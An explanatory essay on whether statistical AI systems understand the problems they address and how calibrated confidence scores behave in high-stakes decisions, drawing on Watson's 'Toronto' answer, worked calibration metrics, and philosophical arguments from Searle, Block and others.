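# Whether statistical AI systems understand the problems they address, and how calibrated confidence scores fail in high-stakes decisions

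## The two questions and the terms they need

A statistical AI system is a computer program that works out its answers from patterns in a large collection of examples. Older programs followed rules written by a programmer. Statistical systems read X-rays, look for cracks in photographs of concrete and answer questions in ordinary language. Many attach a confidence score to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 offered as the probability that the answer is right. Anyone who relies on such a system has two separate questions to ask. The first is whether it understands the problem, in the rough sense of responding to what the question requires. The second is whether its confidence scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right.

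These are separate questions, because a system can miss the point of a problem and still give its answer an appropriate confidence score. A well-known mistake on a television quiz shows this.

### Watson and the U.S. city

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against its two most successful champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Each game ends with one clue that all the contestants must answer. In the first game the category was U.S. Cities, and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson responded "What is Toronto?????" (Markoff, 2011, *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*).

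The mistake came from the way Watson weighed evidence. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the machine ran hundreds of algorithms at once to propose answers and score the evidence for each, and its confidence rose as more algorithms independently reached the same answer. The category title was only weak evidence. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Markoff that in the data the title "U.S. cities" often went with answers that were countries, European cities, people or mayors. In eWeek's *IBM’s Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, he added that "U.S. city" in the clue itself would have counted for more, and that several American towns called Toronto probably added to the confusion. Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?* summarized his explanation by saying that the machine probably didn't recognize that the city had to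 be in America.

So Watson had correctly learned that the quiz's category titles are loose guides, but it applied this to a clue where the title was a firm condition. It made a similar mistake earlier that evening. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* describes a clue that called for a period of art. Watson offered an artist, and the correct period was further down its list with a low probability.

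Watson's confidence score was much better than its answer. IBM's researchers told Markoff that the string of question marks meant very low confidence, and that Watson responded only because the final clue required it to. eWeek reported the confidence as about 30%, while others reported 14%. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013), the IBM team's account of its game strategy, gives Watson's normal threshold for buzzing as close to 50%. Both reported figures are far below that, so Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue.

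Contestants seal their final wagers before they see the clue, as Tesauro and colleagues explain, so Watson's small bet of $947 cannot have reflected any doubt about Toronto. People often tell the two as one story, however, and eWeek presented the bet as the act of a machine that knew it didn't know the answer. Watson computed its final wagers from the scores and from a separate estimate of how likely it was to answer correctly given the category title alone. That estimate came from a model the team had trained on thousands of past categories, and the team names US Cities among the categories where it was unusually low. Watson also had little reason to gamble, since it had $36,681 against Rutter's $5,400 and Jennings's $2,400 by IEEE Spectrum's count.

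Watson therefore computed two low numbers, one before the clue and one after it, and only the second was a judgement on the answer. The answer was wrong, as answers given 14% confidence should be most of the time, but this doesn't show that Watson was calibrated. Calibration is a property of a long run of answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. Tesauro and colleagues report that, over many answers, Watson tended to be slightly overconfident when its score was near 50%.

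### How examples become probabilities

Most current systems are built on a neural network, a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Suppose a hospital wants a network to sort chest X-rays into three classes: pneumonia, some other disease, and healthy. The network takes in the pixels of an image and produces three raw scores, one per class. At first the parameters are random, and so are the scores. To train the network, developers give it an image whose correct class is known, measure the error in its output, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. They repeat this over many thousands of images, then hold the parameters fixed and use the network on new images.

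Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a further step turns them into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax function. For raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose an X-ray gets scores of 2 for pneumonia, 1 for other disease and 0 for healthy. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is pneumonia, with a confidence score of 0.67.

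Training usually penalizes the network based on these probabilities. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Here it is about 0.41 if the patient has pneumonia and about 2.41 if the lungs are healthy. A confident wrong answer gets a large penalty, and over many examples the average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

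That gives some reason to hope that softmax outputs will be calibrated, but no guarantee. The function ensures only that the numbers are positive, add up to 1 and keep the order of the raw scores. If the three scores in the example are doubled to 4, 2 and 0, the answer stays the same but the probability of pneumonia rises from 0.67 to 0.87. A network that doubled its scores on every image would be right as often as before, yet it would report higher confidence. Training can have a similar effect. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can still lower the penalty by stretching its scores further apart, and its confidence then rises above its accuracy on new patients. Softmax also provides no way to abstain. Given a photograph of a knee, the network will still divide a total probability of 1 among pneumonia, other disease and healthy.

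A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, applies the same method to text. Its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in a fixed vocabulary that often has 100,000 or more entries. Given the text so far, the network produces a raw score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In the main phase of training, the "correct class" is the token that came next in an existing document.

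The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. This is the chance that the model would produce that exact string, not the chance that the answer is true. "Chicago" and "The city is Chicago" are the same answer, but the model splits the probability between them, and a false belief that many people have written down may well have a high probability.

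A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply, such as "90%", is a stated confidence. The model generates it token by token, like any other text, so it may not match the probabilities inside the network or the rate at which the model is right. Researchers have to measure whether it does.

### Measuring calibration

Take N answers. Write cᵢ for the confidence score of answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Scores are perfectly calibrated when, for every value p that the system uses,

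P(y = 1 | c = p) = p

A system is calibrated if, among answers with confidence p, a share p is right. To check this on real data, analysts group answers with similar confidence, for example 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and compare each group's mean confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal represent groups whose accuracy was lower than their mean confidence.

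Three measures compress the picture into single numbers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size nₖ of each group k:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus overall accuracy, when that difference is positive:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

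Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them at 0.9 confidence and gets 45 right, and it gives the other 40 at 0.6 confidence and gets 26 right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. Mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78 and accuracy is 71 out of 100, so overconfidence is 0.07. For the Brier score, each answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and each answer at 0.6 contributes 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The sum is 0.45 + 12.15 + 4.16 + 5.04 = 21.8, and dividing by 100 gives 0.218. More than half of that total comes from the 15 answers that were wrong at 0.9.

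Overconfidence is smaller than the ECE because the two groups err in opposite directions. The system's confidence is too high at 0.9 and slightly too low at 0.6, so the errors partly cancel in the overall average. ECE has a related weakness because it depends on how the analyst groups the answers. If all 100 answers are in one group, it falls to 0.07.

It also counts chance variation as error. If answers at 0.6 were right 60% of the time, a sample of 40 would contain 24 right answers on average, give or take about three, so the observed 26 is within the expected range. For the 60 answers at 0.9, the expected number is 54, give or take a little over two, and the observed 45 is far outside that range.

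Discrimination, which the discussion so far has not covered, is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The example has 71 × 29 = 2,059 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 630 of them and the two tie in 1,039, so the AUROC is (630 + 519.5) / 2,059, or 0.56, which is barely better than chance.

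Calibration and discrimination can change independently. If someone corrects the scores after the fact, replacing every 0.9 with 0.75 and every 0.6 with 0.65, the ECE on these 100 answers drops to zero and the Brier score improves from 0.218 to 0.204. The AUROC stays at 0.56 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. If the system instead gives every answer a score of 0.71, the ECE is also zero and the Brier score is 0.206, still better than the original. But the AUROC falls to 0.5, so the scores can't help a user decide which answers to double-check.

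Good calibration is weak evidence of understanding. In its Toronto answer, Watson missed what the clue required but still gave a fitting signal of doubt. A program that gave every answer a score of 0.71 could be perfectly calibrated without reading any of the questions, as long as 71% of the answers continued to be right. It is no safer to infer good calibration from understanding, because people who understand a subject very well can still be overconfident.

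### High-stakes decisions

Watson's mistake cost it $947. It finished the evening with $35,734, and Markoff gives its total at the end of the match as $77,147, more than three times that of either opponent. Mistakes on ordinary clues were just as easy to recover from. A wrong answer subtracted the clue's value from a player's score, and usually another clue followed on which to win the money back. A right answer added the same amount, which is why Tesauro and colleagues could argue that buzzing at 50% confidence would maximize Watson's expected score.

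In a high-stakes decision, errors have serious consequences, one kind of error is far worse than the other, and the harm is hard to reverse. A doctor who sends home a patient with early sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can kill within days, has made a much worse mistake than one who orders an unnecessary blood test. An engineer who passes a cracked turbine blade endangers an engine and perhaps the people near it, while one who rejects a sound blade wastes the price of a blade. When the consequences are this unequal, 50% is not a sensible threshold for acting rather than waiting, and the right threshold depends on how bad each error would be.

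The harm from a calibration error also depends on how the answers are used. In the example, a user who trusted the 0.9 scores would have expected 6 wrong answers among the 60 but got 15. On a quiz show, the nine extra errors lose money. If each answer is a decision that a patient needs no further tests, they mean nine more patients with an undetected illness, all in the group that a busy clinic has the least reason to check again.

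## What it would mean for a machine to understand a problem

Whether Watson understood the clue about Chicago depends on what counts as Watson, what there was to understand, and what "understand" means. In their 2026 review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues put every question of this kind in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T is the target of understanding. They argue that people who haven't settled on S, T and a notion of understanding will talk past one another even when they agree on all the facts.

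In the claim "S understands T", S can be a class of systems (such as language models in general), a single trained model, a model with a search engine attached, or a model together with its user. The choice of S can change whether the claim is true, because an X-ray network and the radiologist who checks it may together understand a case that the network alone doesn't. T also needs to be specified carefully, because a network may have a good grasp of what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray without understanding what it does to a patient.

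Most of the difficulty lies in the concept of understanding. Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together, but they disagree about what this "seeing" involves. Chen and colleagues sort the answers into two main accounts, one based on a system's internal models and the other on its abilities. Either account can also include a requirement about the system's causal history or experience.

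### Two programs that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues try out each account on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP has a finite table of observations: so far in 1 second, so far in 2 seconds, and so on. EQUATION uses Newton's physics and computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the falls in LOOK-UP's table.

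Two invented scientists disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because of its score. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because its formula captures something about the process that produces the distances. Neither has made a factual mistake. Dr Benchmark considers good performance at least part of understanding, while Dr Decode considers it only evidence of understanding, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. The reading is usually a good guide, but a nurse will ignore it if the thermometer has been lying on a radiator.

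### Internal models and abilities

On Dr Decode's model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system. Suppose a test uses only the times in LOOK-UP's table and only includes falls where air resistance hardly matters. The two programs give the same answers, but EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP has only a list. On this account, EQUATION understands more, regardless of how the two programs score.

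AI researchers often look for a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides the system's behaviour. Finding the structure isn't enough, because the system might not use it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a language model that has to make a verb agree with its subject. Researchers can show that the network's internal activity carries the information that the subject is plural, but to show that the network uses this information, they also need to remove it and check that the verb goes wrong. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that we would hesitate to say someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapplied it, even if research showed that their brain encoded the law.

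The account is hard to apply because researchers haven't agreed on which internal properties count, and their methods for finding these properties work only under limited conditions. They have used such methods to conclude that one model represents the board in the game Othello, and to question the map of city streets that another model formed from taxi routes.

An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do. Its precursors include Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, and the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the relevant ability is scoring well on one particular test, LOOK-UP wins by 83 to 76. But people who set tests rarely care only about the items on them. For 2.5 seconds, which isn't in the table, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no answer.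 An ability-based account that counts generalization, meaning success on cases beyond those a system was built from, therefore favours EQUATION, still without considering how either program works inside.

It is difficult to infer a general ability from the tested cases, though. If EQUATION does well on falls in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. A high score can also have a cause unrelated to the ability. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a test that gave an early language model, BERT, an argument and two statements, and asked which statement was consistent with the argument. One item argued that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony." BERT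 did nearly as well as people. The researchers who tested BERT also found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When they changed the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. It had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but is not connected to the problem.

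Exams designed for people raise the same doubt. A high mark on the bar exam is good evidence about a law student because people who score well tend to have relevant knowledge and experience. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, could score in the top 10%. But the model has no experience of legal practice, and the exam may not measure the same ability in it as in students.

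### Causal history and experience

Some philosophers also care how a system acquired its model or ability. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that puts a picture in "class 949". The number stands for strawberries because the training pictures in that class showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries.

A model-based account may need this kind of history too. Millière and Buckner consider a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. To say that the frog is mistaken when a bee causes the state, rather than correctly detecting "fly or bee", we have to say what the state is for. The usual answer is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. In a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection.

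How the two programs were made complicates the comparison between them. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct causal link to falling objects, including the effects of air resistance. That link might give it a narrow understanding of those objects in those conditions, though hardly an understanding of gravity. The example leaves out where EQUATION came from. People who assume its formula was based on real measurements may credit it with more understanding than people who don't, so those who disagree about the programs may really be disagreeing about their unstated histories.

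The idea that understanding requires experience comes from cases such as love and grief. In an example Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. She means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, not that she doesn't know the word. This requirement doesn't settle the cases of LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Chen and colleagues also suspect that experience, where it is needed, causes understanding rather than being part of it. Perhaps only someone who has loved can build an adequate internal model of love, and the understanding lies in the model. People often feel that they understand something when they don't, so the feeling is poor evidence of understanding. The requirement is somewhat plausible for a machine therapist, but much less so for a program that looks for cracks in turbine blades.

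### Searle's Chinese Room

The best-known argument against machine understanding, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), applies to every program, however it works. Searle began with software by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could answer the same way, using stored information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls strong AI claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

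Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and recognizes the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. The people outside call the incoming papers stories and questions, and call what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from the outside he seems to do equally well in both languages, even though he understands only the English stories.

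The man in Searle's Chinese room does everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because programs handle symbols by their form and so have "only a syntax but no semantics".

Chen and colleagues compare the man with his rulebook to a giant version of LOOK-UP, but Searle's claim covers any formal rules that someone might put into a computer. EQUATION is also a set of formal rules, so in his view neither it nor LOOK-UP understands anything. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French better than German, but he puts the programmed computer's understanding at zero.

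The most common objection is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorize the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle argues that the system can't either, because it is now just a part of him.

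That last step is weak. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console. The laptop's operating system can't play the console's games, but the imitation console can, even though it exists entirely inside the laptop. In the same way, the man who has memorized the rules might contain a second system that understands what he doesn't. Searle rejects this possibility. He says the second system has no connection between its symbols and hamburgers, and the only reason to credit it with understanding is that it gives the right answers, when the dispute is over whether right answers show understanding. He adds that a stomach also processes information under some description, so on such loose grounds it would count as understanding too.

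Searle is right that good answers don't settle whether the room understands Chinese. But he treats the man's ignorance as decisive, when it is weak evidence about the whole room, since no single cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle argues that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that a program copies only the formal pattern of brain activity. He accepts that other materials might have the same powers and calls this an empirical question, but it is hard to see how anyone could answer it when the room is assumed to behave perfectly.

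Another objection, the robot reply, adds a camera and moving limbs. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* maintains that language models have made this part of the argument outdated. A model turns each word into a long list of numbers, its position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The essay's simplified example has two axes, deadliness and speed, and puts a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Words with related meanings lie close together, and models that also process images can name an apple in front of a phone's camera. Searle could reply that lists of numbers are formal symbols too. The essay defines understanding as information processing comparable to what happens in a brain when a person understands. It has a reasonable case by that definition, but it doesn't refute Searle, because he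 rejects the definition.

The Chinese Room is also of limited use to someone deciding whether to rely on a system. Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his conclusion, even if correct, does not show how often a machine without understanding will be wrong.

### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues against a narrower view, that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, but his argument also applies to understanding.

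People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers that lists every conversation in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out how a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would reply. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine prints the fourth sentence of a conversation that begins with A, B and C. Its replies make sense for the whole hour, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

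Block's machine is LOOK-UP with a table so large that no question is new. Under an ability-based account, a new question gave us grounds to prefer EQUATION, but that test is unavailable here. If the machine understands nothing, then understanding must require more than giving correct responses, however wide their range.

Block argues that the ordinary idea of intelligence already takes into account how a performance comes about. A defender of the ability-based account could object that he has invented a new meaning for the word "intelligent", and Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by using each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns how Jones did it will stop calling him a genius. Block also thinks that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of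 its own and wouldn't merely echo its makers, so his argument leaves room for a trained network to be intelligent.

Block's machine is also physically impossible. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 30 words. If just one in a billion made a sensible conversation, the table would need 10⁸¹ entries, about ten times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system that converses well on many new subjects can't be relying on such a table. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorize some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in the training data. Broad success on new cases is therefore good evidence that a system isn't just a table, even if understanding doesn't consist in such success.

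More careful sceptics say that language models interpolate, meaning that they do well on cases similar to their training examples and badly on cases unlike them. Suppose LOOK-UP records that a falling object, ignoring air resistance, travels 19.6 metres in 2 seconds and 44.1 metres in 3 seconds. If it draws a straight line between these entries, it gets 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, close to the correct 30.6. If it extends the same line to 10 seconds, it gets 216 metres instead of the correct 490. The improved table is hard to tell from EQUATION inside the range of its data, but it fails badly far outside that range.

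Millière and Buckner find mixed evidence on whether language models understand problems. The best models write valid proofs for competition mathematics problems, but can still fail on variations of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Such failures suggest that the models depend on familiar wording, but they aren't conclusive, because people also reason worse when the content misleads them. For example, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion.

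### Form, meaning and reference

Searle's complaint about syntax without semantics has a more recent counterpart about language models. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020, as Millière and Buckner report, that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning depends on a connection between language and the world, and the text contains only the language. On their view, the model is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more Chinese words.

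One reply draws on a theory of names associated with the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. People today can refer to Napoleon without having met him because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to those who first gave it to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model could join such a chain through the human writers of its training text. They rely on Kripke's observation that speakers can refer to someone even if they know very little about that person or most of their beliefs about that person are false.

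Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Steffen Koch answers that the model's design serves the same purpose, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp would drop the requirement, arguing that even mechanical repetition can pass a name along. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to libraries, whose books have meaning because people wrote them. They admit that the comparison is harder to apply when a model invents names for new things, such as the parts of a picture it has just made out of typed characters.

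The reply from causal chains may well succeed, but it shows only that a model's words refer to things. The reply relies on people's ability to refer to things they barely understand. A hospital visitor who overhears the word "sepsis" can ask a doctor what sepsis is, and the question is about sepsis even though the visitor knows nothing about it. A language model's words could likewise refer to things the model doesn't understand.

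Another reply is that a concept's meaning lies in its connections to other concepts. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, so Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest that a model can learn what a concept means from its relations to other concepts, and text is a rich source of these relations. This comes closer to understanding, but Millière and Buckner object that statistical associations between words may only imitate the inferences that give a concept its role.

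Bender and Koller's premise also fits current systems less well than it fitted earlier ones. Developers now train chatbots on human judgements of their answers, and many models also process images. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of tracking facts about the world, because it favours states that lead to accurate answers. On their view, image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The X-ray network shows why it isn't sufficient. Its images come from real patients, which gives it the link to the world that a text-only model lacks, but it could still learn a shortcut.

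### What if things had been different?

Chen and colleagues use a more practical criterion, from the philosopher James Woodward, to explain what "seeing how things are connected" might involve. Someone who understands a system can answer the question "What if things had been different?" They can predict which changes in one part would alter another and which would not.

EQUATION does well on some of these questions. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, it gives a fall of 3.2 metres in 2 seconds, compared with 19.6 on Earth. Its answer stays the same if the object is twice as heavy, which is correct in a vacuum. But the formula has no term for air, so it can't predict how a feather would fall in a breeze. LOOK-UP's entries include the effect of air, but nothing in the table shows how far the object would fall without air or in weaker gravity.

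The criterion divides understanding into parts that can be tested separately. Block's objection still applies because the criterion is based on ability. In principle, a table could contain the answer to every "what if" question. In practice, the number of such questions grows so fast that a system with a compact model of causes has an enormous advantage. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two main accounts might converge in this way, since whoever writes the "what if" questions must first decide which features of the problem matter.

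EQUATION's errors also bear on a philosophical dispute over whether understanding has to be "factive", meaning that the representations behind it must be true. EQUATION's formula is strictly false of anything that falls through air. Non-factivists argue that science is full of falsehoods that help people understand more, such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents. Factivists answer that the false part isn't what helps. Here they could say that the understanding lies in a truth about gravity, and that leaving out air only makes that truth easier to state.

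Both sides can accept that a simplification is useful only within limits. A physicist knows that the formula works for a steel ball over a short fall and fails for a feather. EQUATION applies it to both without signaling any difference. This is a gap in understanding whatever one concludes about factivity, and it could hurt someone who relied on the answer.

### The state of the disagreement

Researchers remain divided over whether machines can understand language. In a 2022 survey reported by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51% of 480 people working on language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so building better models doesn't automatically settle it.

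People who credit language models with understanding point to the quality of the models' text and their scores on tests of language and reasoning. Critics say that a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. They also warn of the Eliza effect, the tendency to see understanding in any machine with a hint of humanlike behaviour, which is named after a 1960s chatbot that fooled people with very simple tricks.

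Mitchell and Krakauer identify human understanding with concepts that include knowledge of causes. They compare its growth to astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's epicycles, a complicated system of circles that predicted the planets' positions, to Newton's short causal account based on gravity. In 2023 they judged that language models such as GPT-3 and PaLM lacked the abilities this kind of understanding brings, apart from "limited sparks". Later results have weakened that judgement. They also suggested that a machine that succeeds through statistical correlations on a vast scale might have a different kind of understanding, suited to different problems, and this suggestion has held up better.

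Millière and Buckner, writing three years later, reject a common sceptical argument. Developers first train language models to predict the next token, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all the models do, or that they can't also reason. The training goal shaped the models, but knowing that goal isn't enough to tell which processes they learned. Whether those processes amount to reasoning depends on the standard. If reasoning requires a thinker who takes the premises as grounds for the conclusion, the case that language models reason is tenuous. If it requires only general procedures that work regardless of subject matter, there is growing evidence that these networks can learn them, although what a model knows about a subject can override them.

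A system's purpose can help us choose between the accounts. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most for a tool, which favours an ability-based account, while history and experience may matter more for a companion or therapist. Diagnostic and engineering systems are tools, so the important abilities are those that hold up on new cases and under "what if" questions. Evidence about a system's internal model is valuable because nobody can test every case in advance.

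### From language to real-world problems

Mitchell and Krakauer distinguish formal linguistic competence, the ability to produce fluent and grammatical language, from functional competence, the ability to use language reliably in the real world. Solving a real-world problem takes more than reading the words in the question correctly. Suppose a building site manager asks how far a wrench dropped from a 100-metre tower would fall in 10 seconds. EQUATION gives 490 metres, but the wrench would fall only 100 metres, because it would hit the ground after about 4.5 seconds.

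The question is ill-posed because it assumes a fall that can't last 10 seconds. A competent engineer would say so, then ask what the answer is for. The manager may want to know how long people below would have to get clear, which calls for a time, or how large an area to fence off, which can't be worked out from the tower's height alone. The engineer would also know which causes matter. Air resistance has little effect on a falling wrench but a large effect on a loose sheet of plastic, which the wind could carry well past the fence.

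Medicine has the same features. Fever often accompanies infection, so a program can use temperature to predict infection. A doctor also knows that paracetamol can lower the temperature without treating the infection. A program that had learned only the association might report that the patient was recovering. Some questions also can't be answered well without more information. If the right dose of a drug depends on a child's weight and nobody has supplied it, the system has to ask. A classifier with a fixed list of answers can't do that, just as the chest X-ray network couldn't reject a photograph of a knee.

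A confidence score doesn't cover this kind of failure, because it is the probability that the answer is right for the question as asked. Suppose a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung, which often leaves a chest X-ray looking normal. A doctor asks the network whether the image shows pneumonia, and it outputs "no" with a confidence of 0.95. Both the answer and the score may be correct, even though the patient has a clot.

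## What a calibrated score guarantees to a decision-maker, and what it does not

The X-ray network gave a sound answer about pneumonia to a doctor whose patient had a blood clot. Suppose instead that the system addresses the right question, whether the patient has the illness that the hospital would treat. The probability of illness is easier to use in decisions than confidence in an answer. The two carry the same information, since a 0.10 probability of illness is the answer "healthy" with a confidence score of 0.90.

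If a model's probabilities are calibrated, a doctor can take them at face value when deciding whom to treat. But calibration doesn't make the scores informative, and it can fail for particular kinds of patient or stop holding once doctors act on the scores.

### When to act

Measure every cost against the right decision, so that treating an ill patient and leaving a healthy one alone both cost nothing. Two mistakes remain. The doctor can treat a healthy patient, which is a needless action, or leave an ill one untreated, which is a missed case. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are

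treating: (1 − p) × C(needless action)

not treating: p × C(missed case)

Treating is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second. Adding p × C(needless action) to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > C(needless action) / (C(needless action) + C(missed case))

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the costs. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, which is why Watson could sensibly buzz at about 50%. If a missed case costs 19 and a needless treatment costs 1, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. Of 20 patients exactly at that threshold, on average 19 are healthy and one is ill, so treating them all costs 19, and so does treating none. The doctor should treat patients above 0.05, even though most patients just above it are healthy.

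Real thresholds can be about this low. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) uses a threshold of about 0.091 for intensive-care patients. The formula gives that value when a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless action.

No statistical method determines how bad each kind of error is. Someone has to judge how many unnecessary treatments are as bad as one missed illness. That judgment depends partly on how well they believe the treatment works, because leaving an ill patient untreated does harm only if the treatment would have helped.

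### What calibration guarantees

Among patients with a calibrated score of 0.03, 3% are ill, so the average loss per patient is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 if they are left untreated and 0.97 if they are treated. A doctor who trusts the score leaves them untreated, which is the better choice for this group. Trusting the score is also the better choice at every other score, so no rule of the form "when the system gives 0.03, act as if it had given 0.10" would have reduced the loss.

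The most that a user could have saved with such a rule is the swap regret. Write a(c) for the action that is cheapest if the score c is correct, and σ for a rule that replaces each score with another. Then

swap regret = max over σ of (1/N) Σᵢ [cost(a(cᵢ), yᵢ) − cost(a(σ(cᵢ)), yᵢ)]

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows that the best replacement for a score is the observed frequency of the outcome among the cases that received it. Swap regret therefore equals the loss a user would avoid by recalibrating the scores.

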